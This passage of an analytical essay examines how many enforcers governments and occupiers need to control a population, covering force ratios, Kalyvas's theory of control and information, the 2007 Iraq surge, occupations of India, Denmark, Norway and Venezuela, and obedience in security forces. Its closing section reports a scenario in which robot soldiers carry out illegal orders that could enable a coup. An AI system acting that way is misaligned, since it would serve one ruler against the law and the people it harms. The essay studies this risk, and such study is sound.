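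These results are useful only if analysts can count insurgents. Kneece and colleagues refused to use such figures, which are mostly guesses by the insurgents' opponents. Analysts also disagree about whom to include. A full-time guerrilla clearly counts, but a teenager paid once to bury a bomb may not. In half the cases that both Hossack's laboratory and the Center for Army Analysis had studied, their estimates of insurgent numbers differed by a factor of two.

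Shawn Woodford, a historian associated with the Dupuy Institute, argues that this objection goes too far. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016), which shares its title with Friedman's article, he points out that if every estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the ratios would change but their relationship to outcomes would remain. He thinks random errors don't justify discarding the data, and that the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to overturn the ten-to-one result.

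That is a good answer to uniform errors, but not to errors that differ from war to war. If the estimate of insurgents in one war is half the true number, a government with six enforcers per insurgent appears to have twelve. In the Dupuy Institute's data on popular revolts, that error would move the government from the group that won half the time to the group that won three-quarters of the time.

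Even with accurate counts, a low ratio of enforcers to insurgents can be a result of the government's failure as well as a cause, because people join a rebellion that seems to be winning and desert one that seems to be losing. Population size does not respond to the war in this way, which is a point in favour of density.

### When harder wars draw more troops

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments do not choose the size of their forces at random. Suppose extra enforcers always help, and governments use 10 per thousand against weak revolts and 50 per thousand against strong ones. If they win half the time against both, comparing densities with outcomes will show no benefit from numbers, even though the governments would have lost to more of the strong revolts without the extra troops. This could partly explain why Friedman found a small effect.

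Other kinds of selection make numbers look more useful than they are. A government that collapses quickly never has time to build a large force, so it appears in the data as a defeat with few troops. A colonial power that cares little about a territory sends few troops and leaves early. In both cases, low density accompanies defeat without necessarily causing it. Tunisia and Morocco, two of the ten losses below twenty per thousand in the study by Kneece and colleagues, may be examples.

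A common remedy is to add control variables, which let researchers compare wars that are similar in other respects. Friedman found a consistent positive link between density and success with and without such controls. But controls can only adjust for things that somebody has measured. Generals deciding how many troops to request also respond to how determined the rebels seem and how many people secretly support them, which historical databases record badly or not at all. Friedman's check makes it less likely that the whole relationship is an accident, but it cannot show how large the true effect of more enforcers is.

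In another study for the Center for Army Analysis, Steven Goode accounted more directly for the difficulty of the war. He used 42 conflicts from the Army's database to estimate how many troops it took to halt and reverse a given level of insurgent violence. According to the Dupuy Institute, he found that it took at least 2.8 soldiers per thousand residents, and more as violence increased. That minimum is only a seventh of the rule of thumb and not far above the 2.3 police officers per thousand in ordinary American policing, but it applies where violence is low. If the requirement rises with the level of resistance, a single density for all countries will be too high for some and too low for others.

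The method that Kneece and colleagues preferred for their planning estimates has a more obvious selection problem, because it uses only operations that avoided defeat. They fitted a straight line relating force size to population in 30 such operations, including Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. The line gives about 48,500 enforcers plus 22 for every thousand inhabitants. For the invented country's rebellious region, that comes to about 271,000, or 27 per thousand. The method also assumes that each force was the right size, which is doubtful for Bosnia and Kosovo. Estimates for the same country varied by a factor of two or more across the study's methods.

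### Fighting at home or abroad

Most of this research was meant for armies planning to intervene abroad, whose position differs from that of a ruler trying to control their own country. Kneece and colleagues found that campaigns involving forces from developed nations were less likely to succeed at a given density (p = 0.028). They suggest that such countries tend to send troops only after other kinds of help have failed, and that their soldiers face cultural barriers and may look like occupiers.

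The outcomes in their appendix fit this. Of the five governments that won with fewer than twenty enforcers per thousand, four were fighting in their own country: Algeria in the 1990s, Argentina, Mozambique after independence and the Philippines. Governments fought 17 campaigns at home, excluding Chechnya and Northern Ireland, where it is debatable who counts as an outsider. All four with fewer than ten enforcers per thousand lost (Cuba, Nepal, Rhodesia and Uganda). Of the 13 with more than ten, only the Nicaraguan government overthrown in 1979 lost.

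The split is striking, but it rests on only 17 cases, and choosing the dividing line after seeing the results makes it look sharper than it is. Some of these governments also had foreign help. If Chechnya counts as part of Russia, as it legally was, it adds another loss at home, at 54 enforcers per thousand. The safest conclusion is that governments fighting at home have often survived with fewer than twenty enforcers per thousand, but those with fewer than ten have done badly once a serious insurgency was under way.

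*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* also finds that expeditionary campaigns require higher densities than domestic ones. Concentrating on the population takes more enforcers than concentrating on the insurgents, because protecting or coercing civilians requires many people. Among expeditionary campaigns, trying to win "hearts and minds" required a lower density than coercion, contrary to what many planners assume. These findings are only partly independent of Kneece and colleagues' work, because the analysis reuses their outcomes and densities. Dividing 41 campaigns by both place and strategy also leaves very few in each group.

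### Comparisons within a single war

In December 2009 researchers from five organisations met to discuss why their results differed. They recommended that future studies compare places within individual conflicts instead of looking for a single factor that explains insurgencies worldwide. Such comparisons hold more things constant, since the enemy, the country and often the army are the same. They also avoid a weakness Woodford finds in all the large studies, which usually reduce a campaign of years or decades to a single number, often its highest annual total.

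Russia lost the Chechen war of 1994 to 1996 with 60,000 enforcers and won the one that began in 1999 with about 100,000. The density in the area of operations rose from 54 to 116 enforcers per thousand people, partly because Kneece and colleagues used a smaller population figure for the later war. The larger force may have helped, but Russia had also changed its strategy and recruited more Chechens into its forces, so comparing the two wars cannot show how much the larger force achieved on its own.

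In Iraq, the combined density of American, allied and Iraqi forces rose from 13.2 to 19.9 per thousand Iraqis between July 2005 and July 2007. Iraqi recruits accounted for most of the increase. The American "surge" succeeded at about the time the density reached twenty. Kneece and colleagues call this match with the rule of thumb of twenty per thousand a coincidence and consider better strategy and tactics essential to the result.

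They also compare operations in three Iraqi cities in 2005 and 2006. In Ramadi there were about 7 American and Iraqi enforcers per thousand inhabitants, and attacks increased. In Tal Afar there were 29 per thousand, and attacks fell by 54%. In Al Qaim attacks fell by more than 70%, although there were only 16 per thousand. The cities also differed in the Iraqi share of the force, which was about 60% in Al Qaim, half in Tal Afar and 35% in Ramadi.

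An American company commander in Ramadi said his unit had too few soldiers to stay in one place, so residents had no confidence that the troops would be there to protect them. When the soldiers left a neighbourhood, insurgents came back to threaten or punish the people who had cooperated.

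## How enforcers on the ground produce control

Enforcers who stay in a place, which the company in Ramadi could not do, can protect people who give them information. That information lets them go after particular opponents instead of searching every house, and each arrest makes it a little safer for the next person to talk. But after rebels murder an informer, the neighbours keep quiet and the enforcers go back to guessing who their opponents are.

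Armies waste a great deal of manpower when they have to guess who the insurgents are. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem and collects cases of it in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his 2006 book. When a journalist asked an Indian officer in Kashmir why the government kept half a million men there to fight very few militants, he replied that "you don't know who they are". In Vietnam, the CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of the nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents.

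### Who dares to talk

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* is the most influential account of how control, information and violence are related. It distinguishes selective violence, which targets people for what they did, from indiscriminate violence, which hits a group or a place regardless of conduct. Selective violence can deter people from helping the other side, because those who don't help are safer. But it requires information, and civilians have most of it.

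Kalyvas assumes very little about what civilians believe. A farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could find himself at a Vietcong rally at midnight and voting in a government election the next morning, because his behavior depended largely on which side could reach him. The Vietcong would report that 90% of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported a turnout above 95% and near-unanimous support for anti-communist candidates.

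A government fully controls a place, in Kalyvas's definition, when its troops and officials can move there safely by day and by night. Rebels fully control a place when they can keep the government out around the clock. Between these extremes he distinguishes three degrees of shared control, which gives five zones:

| Who controls the village | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Government, fully | Little selective violence, since few residents risk helping the rebels |
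| Government, mostly | Selective violence by the government |
| Both sides equally | Little selective violence by either side |
| Rebels, mostly | Selective violence by the rebels |
| Rebels, fully | Little selective violence; the government shells or bombs indiscriminately |

The middle row is surprising because a village that both sides visit has plenty of people helping each of them, so both sides have many potential targets. But a resident who denounces a neighbour to one side can expect the other to take revenge, so nobody talks and neither side knows whom to punish. Where one side is stronger but not completely secure, its opponents still have some helpers, and residents feel safe enough to name them.

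Suppose a villager values the reward for naming a rebel at 1 and counts a rebel reprisal as a loss of 50. Talking is then worth the risk only if the chance of a reprisal is below 2%. A garrison that cuts the chance from 20% to 10% would still get no names, but one that cuts it from 3% to 1% would start to get them. Extra enforcers spread thinly over a region may therefore achieve little, while the same number concentrated in a few villages could get people there to talk.

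This may also be why Friedman found no threshold in his 171 campaigns. If each village has a different tipping point, a national average would show control rising gradually as forces grow. His data describe whole campaigns, so they cannot test this explanation.

### Tests in Greece, Vietnam and elsewhere

Kalyvas tested the model on the Greek civil war of the 1940s in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. He studied about seventy villages, using interviews, court archives and published histories to reconstruct who controlled each one and who killed whom. A former member of a rebel local committee described the mechanism: "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers."

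*Empirics II*, the chapter on the test, calls the results "broadly supportive" but reports exceptions. Some villages had less violence than the model predicted. Kalyvas thinks that people who had spared each other under pressure felt bound to keep doing so, even when a denunciation would have benefited them. Other villages had more violence than predicted because of revenge, which people mostly took when retaliation was unlikely. The test covered only the Argolid, a single region whose population was ethnically homogeneous, so it needed repeating elsewhere.

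*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews several replications. The closest used the American military's records on individual hamlets in Vietnam, and its results fit the model. Selective violence by the Vietcong was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that were contested, or that the government dominated. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was total.

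Other researchers found armed groups using selective violence in places where the model predicts they would know too little to do so. Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city that right-wing paramilitaries took from guerrillas neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Violence there became more selective over time, as the model predicts. But the paramilitaries also targeted specific individuals in areas that the guerrillas still largely controlled. They got their intelligence mainly from guerrilla defectors, so they did not need information from residents.

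Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that in the West Bank and Gaza, Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions. They attribute this to Israel's much greater power, which let it gather information in places it did not control, and to the split between Fatah and Hamas. Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government also obtained intelligence from contested and rebel-held communities. He argues that the threat of bombardment may have led people to provide it.

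Kalyvas concludes that a side with overwhelming resources can get useful information without waiting for local people to volunteer it, for instance by interrogating defectors. He adds that information may have spread more easily in these cases because the conflicts were long, control often changed hands, and two of the studies dealt with cities. Even so, the findings weaken the first link of the chain, because a rich or ruthless government has ways other than steady presence to learn who the rebels are.

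### Armies in vehicles

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson argued that armies get information through contact with residents, so an army that travels in armoured vehicles learns less than one that walks. They wanted to explain why states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Older armies lived off the land and moved at walking pace, so they had to deal with local people every day. A mechanised army brings its food and fuel from its own depots and can cross a district without speaking to anyone in it. It then struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, and can create new enemies by attacking the wrong people.

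Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and measured how mechanised each army was by its number of soldiers per motor vehicle. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support.

Lyall and Wilson then compared two American divisions that served in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was built around tanks and armoured vehicles. The 101st Airborne Division had far fewer of these and patrolled more on foot. Lyall and Wilson report that the 101st learned more about the local people and used force more selectively, as their theory predicts.

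However, the two divisions also had different territory and commanders. The 4th's area included Tikrit, the home region of Saddam Hussein, while the 101st was based in Mosul, which had a large Kurdish minority. Wilson had served as a planner in the 101st. The 101st was an air assault division that moved its troops by helicopter, so it was not short of machines, but it lacked armour between its soldiers and the residents.

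The statistical result may partly reflect when the armies fought. Almost all the mechanised armies fought after the First World War, when nationalism was spreading through the colonies and foreign powers were arming each other's rebels. Lyall and Wilson adjusted for some of these changes, but there is no large set of mechanised nineteenth-century armies to compare with the later ones.

If vehicles keep soldiers from learning about the population, as the theory holds, each extra soldier should raise the chance of success by less in a heavily mechanised army. Friedman tested this and found that extra troops helped about as much whatever the level of mechanisation. His result counts against the theory, but not decisively. Mechanisation could lower the chance of success by the same amount at every force density, in which case extra troops would still help equally. Extra troops also helped so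 little in his data that a difference between more and less mechanised armies would be hard to detect.

### The surge and the Sons of Iraq

In January 2007, President George W. Bush announced that about 30,000 more American soldiers would go to Iraq. Their new commander, General David Petraeus, moved units from large bases into small posts, had them patrol on foot and made protecting civilians their task. Between May and December, monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to about 500, and American deaths fell from 126 to 23.

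The reinforcement was small for so large a change. Together with the new Iraqi recruits of those months, it enlarged the total force by less than 15%, or about two enforcers per thousand inhabitants. Meanwhile, Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The shift began around Ramadi in the autumn of 2006, when tribes that included former insurgents started working with the Americans, and it became known as the Anbar Awakening, after the surrounding province. As it spread, the United States paid each fighter $300 a month to guard his own area. By the end of 2007 there were 100,000 of these "Sons of Iraq", more than three times the American reinforcement, and their pay came to about $360 million a year.

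A force ratio understates what these recruits contributed. When an insurgent joined, the Americans had one fewer enemy and a new guard who knew his former comrades' names, safe houses and bomb workshops.

In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate the effects of the troops from those of the realignment. They used 193,264 violent incidents recorded by the coalition's headquarters from 2004 to 2008, and interviewed 70 coalition officers. They could date the arrival of the Sons of Iraq in 38 areas. For each area, they fitted one straight line to the incident counts for the three months before that date and another to the counts for the three months after. They expressed violence as a percentage of the area's worst month so they could compare quiet and violent areas.

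In 24 of the 38 areas, violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. On average, it had been falling by 2.5 percentage points a month before they formed and fell by 5.8 afterwards. When these local groups formed, violence still averaged 97% of its level before the surge, so the insurgents had little reason to think the extra troops had beaten them. Biddle and colleagues calculate that if violence had kept falling at the slower pace, it would have been no lower at the end of the surge than in mid-2006.

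They also think the realignment could not have spread without the surge, because Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times before. In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe had a single team of a dozen American special forces soldiers to work with, and al-Qaeda in Iraq killed many of its men. The Anbar People's Council, which seventeen tribal elders formed in late 2005, fared worse. Al-Qaeda bombed its police recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and within weeks had murdered almost half the founders. Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, who led the successful attempt, worked with Colonel Sean MacFarland, whose troops in Ramadi were already using the methods that Petraeus later spread across the country. (Insurgents killed Sattar too, in 2007, but by then the movement was large enough to survive him.)

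These cases support the link between protection and information better than they support the need for reinforcements. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar during the surge, note in a published reply that the province turned against al-Qaeda before the additional troops arrived. A single battalion of Marines and a tribal militia had already defeated the group near the Syrian border in 2005. The Anbar People's Council received no American support and seems not to have asked for any, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether existing forces could have protected it. Lindsay and Long also note that Anbar had five times as many conventional troops per inhabitant as Baghdad before the surge. This somewhat complicates their argument, since Anbar may have managed without reinforcements because it already had so many troops.

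In the same correspondence, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues criticize the statistics more sharply in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013). They object that the Sons of Iraq formed in all 38 areas, so the data can't show whether violence fell just as quickly in areas without them. They also show that fitting a straight line can mislead when violence rises and falls within three months. In eight of the 24 areas that support the thesis, they argue, violence was already falling. Without those eight, only 42% of the 38 areas fit the thesis.

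Hagan and colleagues give more credit to Muqtada al-Sadr, whose Shiite militia had driven Sunnis out of much of Baghdad and who declared a ceasefire at the end of August 2007. Recorded civilian deaths fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. In surveys, the share of Iraqis who said security in their neighbourhood had improved over the previous six months rose from 24% just before the ceasefire to 46% the following March. The Sons of Iraq were also growing during those months, so the ceasefire may not explain all of the improvement. Biddle and colleagues regard the ceasefire as partly a result of the realignment, which freed American brigades to confront the militia and reduced the Sunni threat that had drawn recruits to it.

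Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, go further and call the reinforcement unnecessary. They conclude from the same kind of incident records that violence had generally peaked before the surge and that the momentum had shifted in the autumn of 2006. Biddle and colleagues date the fall in total incidents to May 2007. An early turn would fit the explanation based on realignment in Anbar, but less of the decline could then be attributed to the new troops.

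Biddle and colleagues do describe places where large numbers of enforcers seem to have reduced violence without the Sons of Iraq. In parts of Diyala province, about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi enforcers brought violence down steeply in late 2007. The density there was more than three times the national average, or about 60 per thousand if the average was the 19.9 that Kneece and colleagues calculated for that July. The coalition could not have sustained that density nationwide. Lindsay and Long question even this success. Villagers near Khan Bani Sa'ad, one of the places concerned, told Long that the Americans had left their outpost after about a month and that al-Qaeda had come back almost at once. In Muqdadiyah, another of the places, the coalition had reported a successful neighbourhood watch nearly a year before the date Biddle and colleagues give for the Sons of Iraq, so the soldiers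 there may have had local help.

Foot patrols did not replace firepower either. American airstrikes killed roughly three to four times as many civilians in 2007 as in 2006, according to the two counts that Lindsay and Long cite. The evidence from Iraq shows that local allies mattered and needed protection, but it does not isolate the effect of the last 30,000 soldiers.

### Information without patrols

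A foot patrol learns from what it sees and what residents tell it. Cameras and drones can do much of the watching, and can observe a street all night without anyone there having to speak to a soldier. Language models can translate and compare more intercepted messages, captured papers and interview notes than any intelligence staff could read. Lyall and Wilson's finding does not apply directly to machines built to observe, because the machines in their data carried soldiers past the population and gathered almost no information.

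The change would matter most in the contested villages where Kalyvas expects silence. Residents there keep quiet because the rebels can punish them, but threats do not stop a camera from recording. A government that can identify rebels from recordings could use fewer enforcers to protect informers. Barrancabermeja and the West Bank show that a strong side can use violence selectively in places it does not control. However, the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja relied on defectors, and neither study measured what sensors contributed.

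Identifying people from a distance is harder than watching them, partly because insurgents are so rare. The rebellious region of the invented country has ten million inhabitants and 15,000 insurgents. Suppose software correctly flags 99% of the insurgents and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 14,850 insurgents and 99,850 other people, so about seven of every eight people on the list will be innocent. Cutting the false alarms to one in a thousand still leaves two innocent people for every three insurgents. Force aimed with such a list would be almost indiscriminate for the people living under it, even if the government meant it to be selective. Better data would shorten the list, but rebels also adapt. They can leave their phones at home and talk indoors, and then the government again depends on people choosing to tell it what it most wants to know.

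Protecting people still requires someone or something to reach them in time to stop an attack. If rebels come at night for a shopkeeper who has informed on them, a drone may only produce a recording that helps to catch them later. Cameras also need guarding wherever rebels can move freely enough to smash them. Even autonomous units with good sensors might respond too slowly or mistake a neighbour for an attacker.

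Sensors would also have done little to persuade the tribes in Anbar to change sides. According to Lindsay and Long, the Americans gave the tribes armour, artillery, aircraft, communications, technical intelligence and often money. The tribes already had the local knowledge, and they had their own reasons to switch, including control of a smuggling trade that al-Qaeda was taking from them. Many leaders of the Sons of Iraq also wanted American commanders to keep the Iraqi government's forces out of their areas. They were relying on a promise as well as on firepower, and a ruler with machines would still have to make promises that former enemies believed.

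## Local police, officials and militias, and whether they obey

The Sons of Iraq were largely former enemies whom the Americans had to win over tribe by tribe. Many occupiers have found local help more easily, by using the police, clerks and judges who were already at work when they arrived. An occupier that keeps these officials in their jobs can rule with very few of its own people, as long as the officials keep obeying. Governments also depend on the obedience of their own police and soldiers, and some writers on AI expect machines to end that dependence.

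### British India, Denmark and Norway

Around 1930, Britain had about 62,600 British soldiers, airmen and senior police officers in the provinces of India it governed directly, which had 271 million people. That is 0.23 foreign enforcers per thousand inhabitants. About 357,000 Indians also served as soldiers and police under British command, or 1.3 per thousand. At the same rates, the invented country of 50 million would have about 11,500 foreign enforcers and 66,000 local ones.

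These densities combine counts from several years. Hansard (1931), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists 59,773 British soldiers and 2,205 members of the Royal Air Force. Hansard's *Police Force* gives about 220,000 police in 1927, including some 650 European senior officers. The figure of 137,000 Indian soldiers comes from Hansard (1925), and the census figure comes from Taranaki Daily News' *Indian Population Grows* (1931). Most of the counts are authorised strengths, so the true densities were probably a little lower. The police tables do not list any Europeans in the lower ranks separately.

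British and Indian enforcers together numbered only about 1.5 per thousand people, a lower rate than for police alone in the United States in the 1990s. Britain could manage with so few because Indians did most of the daily work of government. About a thousand senior civil servants, at first nearly all British, oversaw 250 districts through Indian subordinates.

Many of Britain's Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, so the British knew what it would mean if the Indians who served them stopped obeying. Two years later a commission set a ratio of one British soldier for every two Indians in the Bengal army and one for every three in the armies of Madras and Bombay. In 1930 the ratio for the whole army was one to 2.4 (Hansard 1930). The minister responsible told Parliament that the ratio no longer followed a numerical rule and partly reflected technical branches such as the air force and the tank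 corps. Still, about three in ten soldiers were British, compared with roughly one in 340 of the police. In April 1930, two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, an Indian regiment, refused to go into Peshawar against nationalist protesters. The British had other troops to send, and they court-martialled the men who had refused.

Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on the same day in April 1940 but controlled them in very different ways. Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts, army and police, and Germany dealt with the Danish government through ordinary diplomatic channels. According to Aarhus University, that government condemned sabotage and urged people not to support the resistance. Germany therefore needed few soldiers and officials to control the country. At an ordinary European rate of two to three police officers per thousand people, Denmark, with roughly four million people, would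 have had 8,000 to 12,000 police of its own. The number of German troops in Denmark would be a poor measure of how many were needed to control the country, because some were there to defend the coast.

The arrangement broke down on 28 August 1943, when the Danish government refused to declare a state of emergency, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Denmark under German Occupation*. Werner Best, the chief German civilian in the country, had demanded it after a wave of strikes and sabotage. The Germans then imposed a state of emergency themselves and, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, took direct control of the Danish army and police.

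When the occupiers set out to deport Denmark's Jews that autumn, they used German police for the arrests. A German naval attaché, Georg Duckwitz, and other German officials had already warned the Danes. More than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden, and the National Museum of Denmark counts 485 who did not. The Danish police had allowed the Germans to keep a small garrison, but the Germans came to fear that this large body of trained men might join an Allied invasion, and they dissolved the force in September 1944.

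Norway had the heaviest garrison of any country under Nazi occupation. *Wehrmacht in Norway* gives a range of 300,000 to 530,000 troops between 1942 and 1945, among about three million people. This was 100 to 177 troops per thousand people, or five to nine times the rule of twenty. Including Norwegian police hardly changes the total. At two to three per thousand people, there would have been 6,000 to 9,000 police, at most 3% of the number of German troops.

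Most of those troops were in Norway to fight the British. After British raids on Måløy and the Lofoten islands, Hitler became convinced that Britain would invade, and in January 1942 he declared that the fate of the war depended on Norway. WWII Norge's *Fortress Norway* gives a lower peak of 430,000 troops and says that up to 150,000 Norwegians worked for the Germans on airfields, harbours, roads and fortifications. Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts* also describes the garrison as far larger than the occupation required. Treating Norway's troop density as the level needed to control Norwegians would repeat, on a much larger scale, the mistake McGrath warned about in Kosovo.

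### Venezuela after January 2026

A foreign power can also work through a retained government without leaving a garrison. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that took less than three hours, and removed him from the country. President Donald Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela and work with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. In May, *Venezuela's Critical Juncture* (Smilde, Bracho and colleagues, 2026) reported that the United States still had no troops or administrators in the country except its chargé d'affaires.

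Venezuela's own forces stayed in place. Banerjee and Puerta Riera, in *Trump's strategy for Venezuela must include civil-military relations*, put the armed forces at 150,000 and the civilian militia at 200,000 to 300,000. In a population of about 28 million, that is 5 soldiers per thousand people, or 12 to 16 soldiers and militia members if the militia is as large as it is on paper. Police would add to both figures. The number of foreign troops per thousand is practically zero.

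The United States gained a lot this way. Rodríguez's government rewrote the rules for oil and gas and passed a new mining law, and Washington took control of Venezuela's oil sales. An amnesty freed more than 500 political prisoners. But Smilde and colleagues also say the government stalled on freeing the hundreds of remaining prisoners and on easy steps such as ending the censorship of independent news sites.

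Venezuela is therefore good evidence that a foreign power can change some of a government's policies without policing its people, but much weaker evidence that it can control the country that way. Washington mostly asked for economic changes, which left Rodríguez and the generals in their posts. An order to hand power to the opposition leader María Corina Machado would have tested their obedience much more, but the Trump administration did not give one. The armed groups that run smuggling and extortion, some with connections inside the state, also remained. Counting only the American soldiers in Caracas, of whom there were none, understates the force involved, because Trump had threatened a second and larger attack if Venezuela did not cooperate. Counts of enforcers per inhabitant do not include the American fleet and air force behind that threat.

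The method also needs a working government to take over. Gleiman, Garcia and colleagues, in *China's Way of Occupation*, expect that if Taiwan gave in to a blockade or its leaders struck a bargain, its institutions might survive for Beijing to use, and resistance would probably stay civic and digital. An invasion would destroy much of what Beijing needed and leave it with something closer to a counterinsurgency. On their account, the number of enforcers China would need to control the same population depends heavily on how it took the island.

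### What local enforcers are worth

Planners usually expect a foreign army to supply only part of the force. Kneece and colleagues assumed two foreign enforcers for every three local ones. In the rebellious region of the invented country, where the rule of twenty calls for 200,000 enforcers, that means 80,000 foreigners and 120,000 locals.

They call the data behind this assumption "severely limited". In Iraq and Afghanistan they found one to three local enforcers for each foreign one. But among the Army's historical cases with a mixed force, the median foreign share was 53%, which would raise the foreign contingent in the region to 106,000. Even with the more favourable split, and assuming the United States could keep about 200,000 troops in the field, they judged that an American-led intervention would be problematic in 11 of the 54 countries they considered.

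Their model starts with no usable local forces at all. The foreign army secures its bases, begins recruiting and shares the work with local units after a year or so. This describes Iraq after the Americans disbanded its army, but the British in India and the Germans in Denmark had local police from the beginning. Actual mixtures have varied enormously:

| Territory | Foreign enforcers per 1,000 | Local enforcers per 1,000 |
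|---|---|---|
| British India, around 1930 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Afghanistan, July 2007 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Iraq, July 2007 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| Norway, 1942–1945 | 100–177 | 2–3 (assumed) |

The rows for Iraq and Afghanistan are calculated from the total force densities and the ratios of foreign to local forces in Kneece and colleagues. The foreign share was lowest in India, which Britain ruled for generations, and about a third in both Afghanistan and Iraq during serious insurgencies, so a larger foreign share did not mean firmer control.

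Local enforcers may also achieve more than foreign ones. Campaigns that involved troops from developed nations have a poorer record at a given troop density, but a comparison within a single war provides better evidence. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall, 2010) compared "sweeps", in which soldiers searched Chechen villages for insurgents, between 2000 and 2005. After sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens, insurgent attacks fell by about 40% relative to similar sweeps by Russians alone.

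Lyall's tentative explanation is that Chechen soldiers belonged to the same family and social networks as the villagers, so they could identify insurgents and make credible threats against villagers who refused to cooperate. Some had been insurgents themselves, which may account for part of the difference. The finding fits what happened with the Sons of Iraq, but it doesn't justify using local forces in every situation, because the ties that help soldiers find insurgents may also make them unwilling to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives.

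### How many will obey

Force ratios count the people on the payroll. A ruler can use only those who carry out the order:

usable force = headcount × share who obey

Suppose that during a crisis 60% of the invented country's 300,000 enforcers obey, 30% stay in their barracks and 10% join the rebels. The usable force falls to 180,000, or 3.6 per thousand people. The 30,000 who change sides raise the number of insurgents from 15,000 to 45,000, so the government's advantage drops from 20 enforcers per insurgent to 4. At that ratio, governments in the Dupuy Institute's data always lost to popular revolts.

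The share who obey also varies with the order. Police may direct traffic for an occupier but refuse to round up their neighbours for deportation. Each enforcer's choice also depends on what he expects the others to do. A soldier who refuses alone risks prison or execution, but if most of the regiment refuses, there may be nobody left to punish him. Obedience can therefore seem reliable for years and then collapse within days, as it did in East Germany in 1989.

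The best-known numbers on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article and 2011 book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if they produced defections in the security forces.

That figure is easier to understand as a ratio of odds. If it compared ordinary probabilities, campaigns without defections could succeed at most about 2% of the time. If a campaign has a one-in-four chance of success without defections, its odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 15 to 1, or a 94% chance. The effect is still huge, but part of it surely arises because soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who already seems to be losing.

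Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar in September 2025, and the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, the army's corps for personnel, administration and technical services, urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. CAPSAT is not the army's main fighting force, yet it had also helped Rajoelina to power in 2009.

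In Beijing in 1989, by contrast, the army obeyed. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused in May to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. A court martial later sent him to prison for five years. His army entered the city under other officers and was among the units that fired on civilians on the night of 3 June. Xu was far more senior than anyone at CAPSAT, but he refused alone and weeks before the shooting, which gave the leadership time to replace him.

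Rulers work hard to ensure that anyone who refuses orders does so alone. Banerjee and Puerta Riera describe how Hugo Chávez and his successor, Maduro, did this in Venezuela. Chávez purged 100 generals and other senior officers after a failed coup in 2002. The military ran fourteen companies, and officers held posts in ports and other state projects, where some profited from drug trafficking. A counterintelligence service with Cuban training watched the officers, and any plotters would also have had to contend with the militia, a second armed force. Venezuela ended up with about 2,000 generals and admirals, or 1.3% of its military, compared with 403 in Brazil, whose military is more than twice the size.

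The arrangements that protected Maduro stayed in place after his capture. Machado had claimed the support of 80% of the military, a figure that drew on the conduct of the soldiers who guarded ballots in the 2024 election. After the capture, Edmundo González, her ally and the opposition's candidate in that election, called on the armed forces to recognise him as president. They did not, and the defence minister declared their support for Rodríguez. Even if Machado's figure reflected what soldiers wanted, it was a poor guide to how they would act, because they still had the same commanders, the same pay and the same officers watching them.

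### Machines that would not refuse

Police and soldiers may disobey because they have relatives in the crowd or fear standing trial later. If machines did their work, the share who obey might rise to 100%, and a ruler would not need generals' companies or spies among the officers to keep the forces loyal. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience might also stop working, and that AI systems could eventually replace the supporters who helped in the coup.

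Forethought expects strong pressure to build military AI that follows the law, and does not think it will be loyal to one person by default. In one of its scenarios, a head of state rushes robot soldiers into service during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that could enable a coup. Whether machines would refuse such orders therefore depends on choices people make beforehand, and a legislature could insist on a different choice.

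Machines would also change the pattern of refusal, because those running the same software would tend to work or fail together, whereas people refuse individually or by unit. Suppose a ruler needs half the force to stay in power. If 30% of human enforcers refuse, the remaining 70% are enough. If the enforcers are machines, and there is a 30% chance that a fault, a legal limit in the software or a hidden instruction stops the whole fleet, an average of 70% still obey, but the ruler has a 30% chance of losing power.

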